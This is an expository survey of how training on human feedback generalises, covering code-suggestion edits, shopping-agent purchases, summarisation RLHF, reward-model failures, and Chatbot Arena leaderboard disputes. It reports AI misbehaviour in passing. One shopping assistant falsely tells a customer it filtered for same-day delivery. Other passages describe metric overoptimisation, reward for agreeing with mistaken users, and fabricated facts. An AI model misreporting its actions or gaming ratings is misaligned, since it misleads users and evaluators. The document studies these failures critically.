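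GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to get right but saves almost no work. GitHub therefore began to measure how many of the accepted characters programmers kept, and reports a 20% increase for its new model. This measure excludes suggestions that people accept and then delete, but unnoticed mistakes still count in the model's favour.

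### Learning from the final edit

A programmer's edit is a correction, like those crowdworkers wrote for Meta's search-based chat systems, but it comes from ordinary work. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such edits to train a code-suggestion model with about 7 billion parameters at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. (They are not the team that trained models on puzzle games.) When the assistant made a suggestion, the system recorded the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer had moved on, it extracted the text now between those two passages. A language model kept only the part that would have made a sensible suggestion, and further checks removed faulty or unsafe code. Supervised fine-tuning then trained the code-suggestion model to produce the remaining text.

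Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent Cloud's own developers, whose edits had supplied the training data, rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, with increases in every group of programming languages. This is useful evidence that the gain generalises, but the external users were doing the same kind of task, and the outcome measured was still acceptance.

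The steady rise over five months is weaker evidence for repeated feedback than it looks, because it doesn't isolate the effect of collecting new reactions to each updated model. Dong and colleagues used a fixed set of 50,000 examples for their main training, and they attribute the gains to improvements in how they extracted, rewrote, checked and mixed the data.

The assistant's share of all code rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, a much smaller increase than in the acceptance rate. If the number and length of suggestions and the total amount of code had stayed the same, the higher acceptance rate would have raised this share to about 49%. The new model may therefore have made fewer or shorter suggestions. The method does teach it when to suggest nothing, but Dong and colleagues don't report the length of suggestions.

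They describe acceptance as a measure that models can't game, which is hard to reconcile with GitHub's experience. They also used live A/B tests to adjust the mix of training examples, so acceptance was partly a target of development as well as a test of the result. They chose not to emphasise standard programming benchmarks because, they argue, these are a poor guide to performance on messy company code. That criticism is reasonable, but it leaves the study without a test of whether the suggested code was correct.

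The final edit is probably a better sign of correct code than a heart or a single key press, because programmers have to work with the code they keep, and many will have run it. However, the system treats the code as final when the programmer moves elsewhere or changes the surrounding text, which may happen before any test. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final version may be a quick workaround. If a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion and leaves it unchanged, the model's mistake can also become a training example unless the automatic checks catch it.

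### Purchases and complaints

A purchase is a signal that costs the customer money, unlike a click. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs from an assistant on the Chinese shopping site JD.com to train a model with 8 billion parameters. They first rewarded the model for ranking the purchased product near the top of its recommendations. The standard formula for this reward gives one point for first place, half a point for third, and nothing below tenth.

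They then trained the model on how customers had responded. They gave a copy of the model the customer's next message, such as a complaint that a product was too expensive, and had the copy use that message to judge each word of a new reply. The model learned to match those judgements without the message, so that it might anticipate the complaint next time.

In tests on past conversations, the untrained model put the purchased product first 26.8% of the time. Training on purchases raised this to 41.1%, and adding the customers' messages raised it to 42.1%. The messages had more effect on the replies. The share that resolved the customer's concern, as scored by a language model, was about 55% before training, 57% after training on purchases and 60% after adding the messages.

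The purchase measure does not depend on anyone's opinion of the reply, but it covers only conversations that ended in a purchase, and customers chose from the products the earlier assistant had shown them. A customer might have preferred a product that was never shown, or might have returned the purchase later. Zhang and colleagues did not report a live test, so it is unclear whether customers would have bought more or been happier with the new model.

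One of their examples of success shows how the measure of resolved concerns can fail. A customer wanted an outfit that would arrive the same day. The original assistant recommended several outfits whose listings gave an expected delivery date of the next day. The trained model recommended some of the same outfits, told the customer it had filtered for same-day arrival, and mentioned 30-minute express delivery. The language model judging the replies marked the concern as resolved. If the delivery dates in the listings were right, the new reply was more convincing than the original but still wrong. The judge would have had to check the reply against the listings to catch the error.

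## Summaries and instructions unlike those annotators rated

Tencent's code assistant had new, external users, but they wanted the same kind of help as the developers whose edits had trained it. InstructGPT's gains likewise carried over to new labelers, but these labelers judged answers to familiar kinds of prompts. A harder test is to train a model on ratings of one kind of text and then have it handle another.

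### From Reddit posts to news articles

OpenAI ran an early test of this kind two years before InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. The models first learned to imitate summaries by the people who wrote the posts. The team then collected about 65,000 comparisons from hired labelers and applied RLHF. Labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

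The researchers then had the models summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. Labelers scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on overall quality, coverage, coherence and accuracy (whether the article supported the summary's claims). The models trained on feedback did significantly better than those that had only imitated Reddit summaries. The largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long.

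According to the paper's abstract, these summaries are nearly as good as the human-written references that come with the articles. This is less impressive than it sounds, because labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. The researchers checked this result by hand and generally agreed with the labelers.

The comparison with imitation is better evidence, but some of the advantage of feedback may have come from extra human work. The feedback took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries for the supervised models.

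The reward model also generalised to news summaries, where its largest version agreed with labelers about as often (66.5% of comparisons) as they agreed with each other (66.9%). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a Reddit summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, so it was sensitive to at least one kind of factual error. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

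### What "generalises" can mean

A claim that training on feedback generalises can mean any of three things:

- the model does better on new inputs than it did before the feedback;
- it does better on new inputs than a model trained by another method;
- it does as well on new inputs as on the kind that people rated.

Suppose feedback raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 40% on questions unlike those people rated. The model now answers 70% of familiar questions correctly. A model trained by imitation answers 45% of the unfamiliar ones correctly. Imitation therefore helped more than feedback on unfamiliar questions, and the model trained with feedback is still much less accurate on them than on familiar ones.

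The popular claim that gains carry over requires only that the model do better than it did before feedback. Stiennon and colleagues started RLHF from the imitation-trained model, so when the RLHF model beat it on news, it improved on both its starting point and the rival method, imitation training. They did not show that the model was as good at summarising news as Reddit posts, because the news and Reddit reference summaries differ in quality.

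### Imitation, selection and RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) separated these questions more carefully by comparing supervised fine-tuning, best-of-n sampling with 16 outputs, and RLHF with PPO. All three were based on the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama. Best-of-n sampling and RLHF both use a reward model, so any difference between them should come mainly from reinforcement learning.

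| | Summaries | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | Reddit authors' summaries | Answers by an older OpenAI model |
| Human feedback | Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons | Comparisons from the AlpacaFarm project |
| Familiar test | Other Reddit posts | New instructions, generated the same way as those in training |
| Unfamiliar test | CNN and Daily Mail articles | AlpacaEval (a mix of public collections) and Sequential Instructions (requests with several steps) |

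GPT-4 judged whether each output was better than a reference. People had written the reference summaries, and the older OpenAI model had written the reference responses to instructions. The researchers calculated each method's generalisation gap from its win rates, the share of its outputs that GPT-4 judged better than the reference.

RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test. Best-of-16 did better still on summaries, while RLHF did best on instructions. All three methods did worse on news than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts, so RLHF already had most of its lead over supervised fine-tuning on Reddit. The drops on AlpacaEval were also about equal. RLHF dropped much less than supervised fine-tuning only on Sequential Instructions.

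In the abstract, Kirk and colleagues conclude that RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, particularly as the test inputs become less like the training data. The claim about larger shifts depends on one set of instructions. Moving from Reddit to news is also a large shift, but the gap there was no smaller for RLHF than for supervised fine-tuning. In the discussion section, they are more cautious, calling the results mixed and saying that RLHF generalises about as well as supervised fine-tuning, or slightly worse, on the easier shifts.

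To check GPT-4's verdicts, Kirk and colleagues had two people judge the outputs for 25 inputs from each summary test. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model's summary to the reference.

| | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, supervised fine-tuning | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit, RLHF | 40% | 48% |
| News, supervised fine-tuning | 8% | 30% |
| News, RLHF | 24% | 30% |

On news, GPT-4's ratings put RLHF 16 points ahead, while human raters saw no difference. With so few articles, each human figure could have a standard error of up to nine points, so this check can't overturn the main result, and Stiennon and colleagues' labelers did find an advantage on news. Still, the disagreement means GPT-4's scores alone can't establish how large the advantage is. On instructions, the RLHF models also tended to write longer answers, which GPT-4 is known to favour. None of the tests measured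 how many outputs were correct.

Kirk and colleagues mention a possible reason for RLHF's advantage, though they did not test it. An example answer may contain a fact the model never learned, and imitating it teaches the model to make statements it has no basis for. RLHF rewards answers the model produced itself, so it does less to encourage such statements.

Later work suggests that the choice of examples matters at least as much as the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of supervised fine-tuning's poor reputation to training on prompts whose wording never changes. When the examples included varied prompts and worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can generalise better than reinforcement learning when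 the data is carefully mixed and both methods use the same number of sampled answers.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which trained models to predict their own behaviour, found the opposite. On new tasks, every recipe that included imitation scored below the untrained model, while every recipe that used only reinforcement learning scored above it. These three studies are about reinforcement learning in general, not human ratings, but they make it hard to treat Kirk and colleagues' ranking as a fixed property of the methods.

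### Less varied outputs

Kirk and colleagues also had the models write 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Best-of-16 did not reduce the variety between posts on these measures, so the reward model alone can't explain why RLHF did.

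A stronger KL penalty made the summaries both worse and less varied, even though it should keep the policy closer to its more varied starting point. For instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model answers each question correctly in five of ten attempts, and training then makes it give the same answer every time. It will now always be right on some questions and always wrong on others. If these are equally common, accuracy is still 50%. Users also lose a useful warning, because they no longer see conflicting answers, at least one of which must be wrong.

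Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring factual consistency when they used a separate language model to check whether sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another. The RLHF summaries were more alike than those from supervised fine-tuning, but on this measure they found no meaningful difference between the two methods.

Adding a reward for novelty can recover some of the lost variety. On Reddit summaries, the method in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) increased variety over ordinary PPO by an average of 18% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% for a 3-billion-parameter one. RLHF also isn't responsible for every change in variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether researchers measure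 it in the model's next-word predictions or its finished outputs.

### How reward models fail on unfamiliar text

Whether RLHF helps on prompts that nobody has rated depends on how well the reward model scores the answers. A reward model learns which features of an answer predict people's choices in its training data, but on unfamiliar text those features may no longer predict quality. The model may then become less accurate, picking the worse answer more often. It may also become badly calibrated. If answers it rates as better with 88% confidence are better only 65% of the time, training pushes the policy towards them harder than it should.

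LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured both problems in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a publicly available reward model and the Reddit summary comparisons, and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages.

| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
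|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so translating everything removed about a third of the reward model's advantage over chance. Unfamiliar summaries lowered accuracy far more than unfamiliar posts did. The translation software may have caused part of the fall by blurring the differences that made people prefer one summary to another.

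LeVine and colleagues also corrupted the English text by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. On slightly corrupted summaries, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, making it overconfident. On badly corrupted ones, its confidence fell as well, and it was better calibrated than on normal text. Slightly unusual answers are therefore a greater risk for developers than obvious nonsense. The researchers don't claim that random words resemble any real change of material.

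Even when the posts were completely random, the reward model's accuracy fell less than expected. This suggests that it scored the summaries largely without comparing them with the posts, which is a poor way to detect false statements. The reward models in the disputed reading experiment had the same limitation, because their input left out the story.

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar text from the reward model's scores, treating low scores for both answers as a warning sign. Given one ordinary example and one whose post and summaries had both been translated, the method identified the translated one about 77% of the time. That might help a developer decide what to send to annotators, but it would miss many cases.

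*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same weakness mathematically. It proves an upper limit on the error from training on a finite sample. The limit is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes a simple, linear reward model and training data that adequately cover the features the reward depends on. If the data contain no legal questions, more of the same data may not supply the features that matter in law.

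### One reward model for several languages

LeVine and colleagues did not train a policy with the less accurate scores. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) did train policies, using reward models trained on human ratings in one language to improve a model's output in another. Their results were much more encouraging. They tested summaries in six languages (English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese) and open-ended dialogue in three.

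For selected pairs of languages, fluent speakers compared the new outputs with those of the model before this step, and in the best cases they preferred the new ones more than 70% of the time. A larger Google model, PaLM 2, judged all 30 pairings for summaries. With best-of-n sampling, the average win rate was 58.8%, where 50% would mean no improvement. Translating the ratings and training a new reward model on them gave a slightly lower rate of 57.5%.

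These results are consistent with LeVine and colleagues' findings. A reward model that picks the better of two answers 64% of the time, rather than 72%, is still more accurate than chance. Feedback in English can therefore improve a model's answers in Spanish even if the reward model is less reliable in Spanish.

In some cases, a reward model from another language worked better than one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that overoptimisation is the cause. If highly rated German summaries shared certain words, a German reward model might reward those words, and a policy writing in German could learn to overuse them. A policy writing in Spanish would rarely produce them. To check this, the team tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. The counts explained 65% of the variation when the model was used in its own language and 63% when it was used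 in another, a small difference in the expected direction.

The main experiments still needed material in the target language, because the policy first learned from example outputs written in it. When machine translations replaced these examples, best-of-n results became much worse. Much of that loss came from a mismatch in the kind of text, such as news articles in one language and how-to guides in another. Reinforcement learning results declined less, except in some runs where training broke down.

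### Unseen subjects and tasks

Reward models have performed worse when the subject or task is new than when only the language of the summary changes. A new subject or task can change what makes an answer good.

Reward models can perform poorly even within ordinary chat. In *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of answer pairs for testing them, one leading model chose correctly on 98.3% of standard chat pairs and 65.8% of hard ones. Another scored 97.8% and 50.7%, so on the hard pairs it did about as well as guessing. The prompts in that collection came from existing datasets, which may have made them easier. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses unseen prompts written by people. Most of its 1,865 cases have one good answer and three bad ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), so guessing on those would score 25%.

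*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested how well reward models separated right from wrong answers on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. For several well-known reward models, the probability that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, averaged over the benchmarks, was between 0.50 and 0.66, depending on which model had written the answers. Random scoring would give 0.50. A policy trained on such scores could learn to give more appealing answers in a new subject without getting many more of them right.

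More recent tests have had mixed results. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained reward models on three specialist fields and tested them on chat. Its method raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.0%, while a standard method that mixed the three fields lowered it to 58.1%. On one creative writing test, the standard method scored higher, at 67.7% against 65.0%.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) tests a reward model separately on new agents and new tasks. The model predicts whether an agent will succeed from a record of its steps. On agents it had not seen, it scored 0.80 after training on one other agent and 0.84 after training on two, close to the 0.86 it reached on familiar agents. On unseen sets of tasks, it did no better than a version without this training, no matter how many other sets it had been trained on. The training used outcomes instead of human ratings, but the contrast is relevant to iterated RLHF, where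 comparisons from a wider range of policies may help a reward model judge the next policy but still leave it unable to judge a new kind of task.

Training can transfer to new subjects. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model trained with an automatically improved reward for medical questions also gained 6.6 points on hard questions in finance and law, and 8.0 points on a test that included chemistry and consulting. With the unimproved reward, the gains were only 1.2 and 4.7 points. In *MemReward* (2026), a program learned to predict whether answers were correct and supplied rewards for three datasets outside its original training. Models trained on those rewards scored within a point of models trained on all the true labels. Neither reward came from human ratings, so these results show that a good reward can help in a new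 field, but not that human ratings can supply such a reward.

Whether gains carry over to unfamiliar questions can also depend on the length of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models against checklists of what a good answer should contain and tracked a gold score on unfamiliar questions. In its medical experiment, the gold score rose to 31.2% by step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. In the science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A single test at step 240 would have shown that the medical gains carried over, but not that further training would reverse some of them.

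### Feedback that spreads too far

Feedback can also generalise too far. Someone who tells an assistant "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" may still want emojis in messages to friends. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found that several common ways of applying such feedback also changed the model's answers to unrelated prompts.

Their remedy, C3PO, turns a one-sentence comment into training data. Suppose the comment asks for code without explanations in reply to Python questions. The method has four steps:

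1. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the comment applies, such as a request for a simple Python program.
2. It also writes prompts that only seem related, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular. A public dataset supplies prompts with no connection to the comment.
3. The original model answers all of them, then revises its answers to the relevant prompts to follow the comment.
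4. Training uses DPO to favour the revised answers over the originals on relevant prompts, and supervised fine-tuning to preserve the original answers on all the others.

The team tested 100 comments, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4, on a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral. The first column of results shows how much better the model followed the comment where it applied, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second shows how much that behaviour changed where it should not have.

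| Method | Improvement where relevant | Unwanted change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Comment added to every prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on relevant prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Without examples of prompts where the feedback shouldn't apply, DPO changed the model's behaviour on those prompts more than it improved it on the prompts where the feedback should apply. C3PO removed most of the unwanted change and kept much of the benefit. A rating of a single answer doesn't show where a correction should apply, so that information has to come from elsewhere. For example, an annotator who prefers the shorter of two replies about Python doesn't indicate whether replies about history should be shorter too.

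GPT-4 assigns most of the scores, and simple rules are used for comments that a program can check, such as a limit on length. The scores cover only the behaviour that the comment was about. If a model kept its emojis in the right places but became worse at arithmetic, this test would not detect the decline. Chen and colleagues expected this kind of decline in their shape-game model.

Stephan and colleagues also added together adapters trained separately for two comments. The combined model followed both comments about as well as the separate models had followed one each, with no increase in unwanted changes. They tried this with only ten pairs of comments, so it's unclear whether the method would still work after dozens of corrections, some of which might conflict.

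## Training on votes from a public leaderboard

Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated one kind of text, whereas visitors to the website Chatbot Arena rate answers to whatever they ask. Developers compete for a high place on the site's leaderboard, so a model trained on its votes may learn to please visitors without becoming more accurate, even though such varied prompts might help gains generalise.

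### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project from the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that one model is better, that the two are tied or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors' votes agreed well with expert raters' judgements. The site had collected 240,000 votes at the time and about three million by 2025.

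The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, which gives each model a score β, much as a reward model gives each answer a score. It then converts β to a more readable scale:

Arena Score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) · β

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their comparisons, and one rated 10 points above should win 51%. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about six points, so models several places apart may be equally popular. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that a single score per model gives inaccurate odds for closely related models, such as two sizes of the same model, but correcting for this hardly changes the ranking.

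The votes measure preference because the site has no answer key and visitors often can't tell which answer is right. The prompts also reflect who visits. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that one released set of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that Compar:IA, a similar site backed by the French government, describes its ranking as a measure of preference, not accuracy.

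### Who gets the data

Singh and colleagues mainly object that a few companies receive most of the benefit from visitors' unpaid work. A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the developer can request only 20% of the data from the model's comparisons. The researchers estimate that OpenAI has received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have received 29.7% between them.

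LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and says the correct share for open models is 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about whether to count open-weight models. The revised version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 38.6% with open-weight models included, which is close to LMArena's figure.

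The two sides also disagree about how often each model should appear. One Google model took part in 34% of the comparisons the researchers sampled on its busiest day in early 2025, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Access to recent prompts is valuable because some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A developer with December's data could therefore prepare its model for some of January's prompts.

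### An experiment with Arena data

Singh and colleagues estimated the value of this data by fine-tuning three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere. All three received the same amount of training, but Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks.

The models were tested on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. On ArenaHard, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as the tested models.

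| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of up to 112% according to the paper's abstract. Accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. With about 14,000 questions, each MMLU score has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so the difference between the first and last models could be due to chance. The 2.1-point drop for the model trained on 30% Arena data is probably not due to chance, but accuracy did not keep falling as the share of Arena data rose.

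Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena. The experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on Arena-like prompts without gaining knowledge. But MMLU is unlikely to show a benefit from this kind of training, since RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores either. Open-ended questions from another source would have been a better test of whether the improvement generalised.

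The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the votes. It varied the share of Arena conversations in the training data, so the models may have learned from the prompts, the answers or both. If some ArenaHard prompts closely resembled training prompts, part of the gain may have come from familiarity.

LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge and contains no human votes, so the experiment can't show how a model would score on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because earlier work had found a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and those from visitors' votes. Newer evidence makes that link look weaker. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.48 between Arena's human ranking and the rankings produced when language-model judges compared models with one fixed opponent. The two figures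 cover different models and aren't directly comparable, but LMArena is right that nobody should read the 112% as a forecast for the leaderboard.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

Developers can also use votes without training on them. Before a release, a company can enter several versions under code names and publish only the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling applied to models instead of answers, and in both cases the top score is partly luck.

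In early 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private model versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. They identified the developers mostly by asking the models who had trained them, so some attributions may be wrong.

If N versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of σ, the paper estimates that the highest score will be too high by

σ √(2 ln N)

For 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives an upper bound of 17.7 points. The exact average is nearer 14, and LMArena estimates about 11, so the two sides largely agree about the effect of luck. They also agree that it disappears as new votes arrive.

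The larger dispute is about testing versions that really differ. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although the paper elsewhere gives about 100 points for 10 versions. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ, and that they chose this amount arbitrarily. It adds that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

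That defence is reasonable if visitors prefer the version that is better for users in general. But if two versions are equally accurate and one is more charming, fresh votes will confirm that visitors prefer the charming one, and it will keep its higher score.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replies that the margins of error overlap, but the complaint is that a company allowed to discard the lower score can benefit from that error until more votes come in. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

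Whether LMArena favoured certain companies is disputed. The researchers believe only some developers knew they could test several versions at once. LMArena says its rules have been public since March 2024, that any developer could do the same if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena is defending its own conduct and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

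LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions and to mark the models it has retired. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta ran its private tests just before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. One of the new models, Maverick, reached second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the version that ranked second was optimised for conversation and was not the one people could download.

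In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it would change its rules to prevent similar confusion, and it released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for the public to inspect. Meta had partly disclosed this in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, by crediting the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

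LMArena then added the released version, and The Decoder (2025) reported on 12 April that it ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which were months old.

The difference in rank exaggerates the difference in votes because, as The Decoder cautions, neighbouring models often have very close scores. Still, two versions of one model ranked 30 places apart, and the higher one had been adapted to voters' preferences. Someone who downloaded Maverick because of its rank therefore got a model that visitors liked much less. The rankings don't show which version made fewer factual errors.

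### Adjusting for length and style

In August 2024, before either controversy, the site's operators had begun to publish a second ranking that adjusts for presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here z measures how the two answers differ in style, meaning their length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and γ is the weight voters seem to give that difference. The β scores then estimate how often each model would win if the answers were alike in style.

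For length, z starts from the difference between the two answers' token counts, divided by their total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give a value of 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. LMSYS then normalises these values so that the weights for different features are comparable. Length had a weight of 0.249, and no other feature had a weight above 0.031. An answer one normalised unit longer than an otherwise equal answer would win about 56% of the time, as if its model led by 43 Arena points.

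Some models moved a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Rank after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Adjusting for length can penalise a model for showing its reasoning. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer and more likely to be right, but the adjustment treats its length as a matter of style. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and says that randomised trials would be needed to measure the effect of length itself.

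The adjustment for length and format also leaves in the effects of other differences between answers, such as warmth, flattery and confidence. The operators later noticed that newer models sounded more emotional, and *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the adjustment to emojis and sentiment. Even this wouldn't remove the reward for agreeing with a mistaken user, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Arena's votes. Nor would it distinguish an answer with a false statistic from one with a true statistic if both had the same length, format and sentiment.

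### Votes and factual accuracy

Models that do well on knowledge tests also tend to do well in Arena. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.65 between models' Arena ratings and their results on question-answering tests, including medical ones. This doesn't show that training on votes makes a model more knowledgeable, because stronger pre-training can improve both. Singh and colleagues' experiment raised the win rate on ArenaHard without raising the MMLU score.

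Voters penalise some faults they can see. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined people's choices between answers to research questions. A mismatch between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered an answer's estimated win rate by 10.1%, while more diverse citations raised it by 11.7%. A reader can spot a missing reference without knowing the subject. Checking whether a cited paper supports the claim takes much longer, and neither measure covers that.

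*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked facts in a small sample of conversations from outside Arena. Most of the 50 cases were about recommendations, emotions or opinions. It identified 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up. The sample is far too small to estimate an error rate, but it suggests that many votes contain little information about facts, and that the rest depend heavily on what the voter already knows.

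Voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both bad" rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same person, identified imperfectly by network address, and after controlling for the type and difficulty of the prompts. Among votes with a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

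For developers who collect feedback in rounds, this means a "bad" vote from 2024 is not equivalent to one from 2023, while a choice between two answers is more stable. It also makes approval a poor measure of progress. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all comparisons was almost the same, at 20.6% and 19.4%.

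Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the harsher votes. People may have begun to expect more from an answer, or they may have read more closely and noticed more flaws. Only closer reading would make the votes a better guide to accuracy. The voting records contain no prompts or answers, so they can't show how many false statements people caught.

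## Image generators trained on human ratings

A generated picture is accurate if it shows what the prompt asked for, whether or not it is attractive. If the prompt is "two green dogs on a table", a beautiful picture of three dogs is inaccurate. Anyone can spot that mistake by counting the dogs, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena often can't tell whether an answer is true. Human feedback should therefore be a good way to make image generators more accurate, provided that researchers ask raters whether a picture matches the prompt and not only whether they like it.

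### Measuring what a picture shows

The most widely used automatic test is *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023). It has 553 short prompts in six groups: one object, two different objects, two to four of the same object, an object of a given colour, two objects in given positions, and two objects of different colours. The last group is hard because generators often swap the colours.

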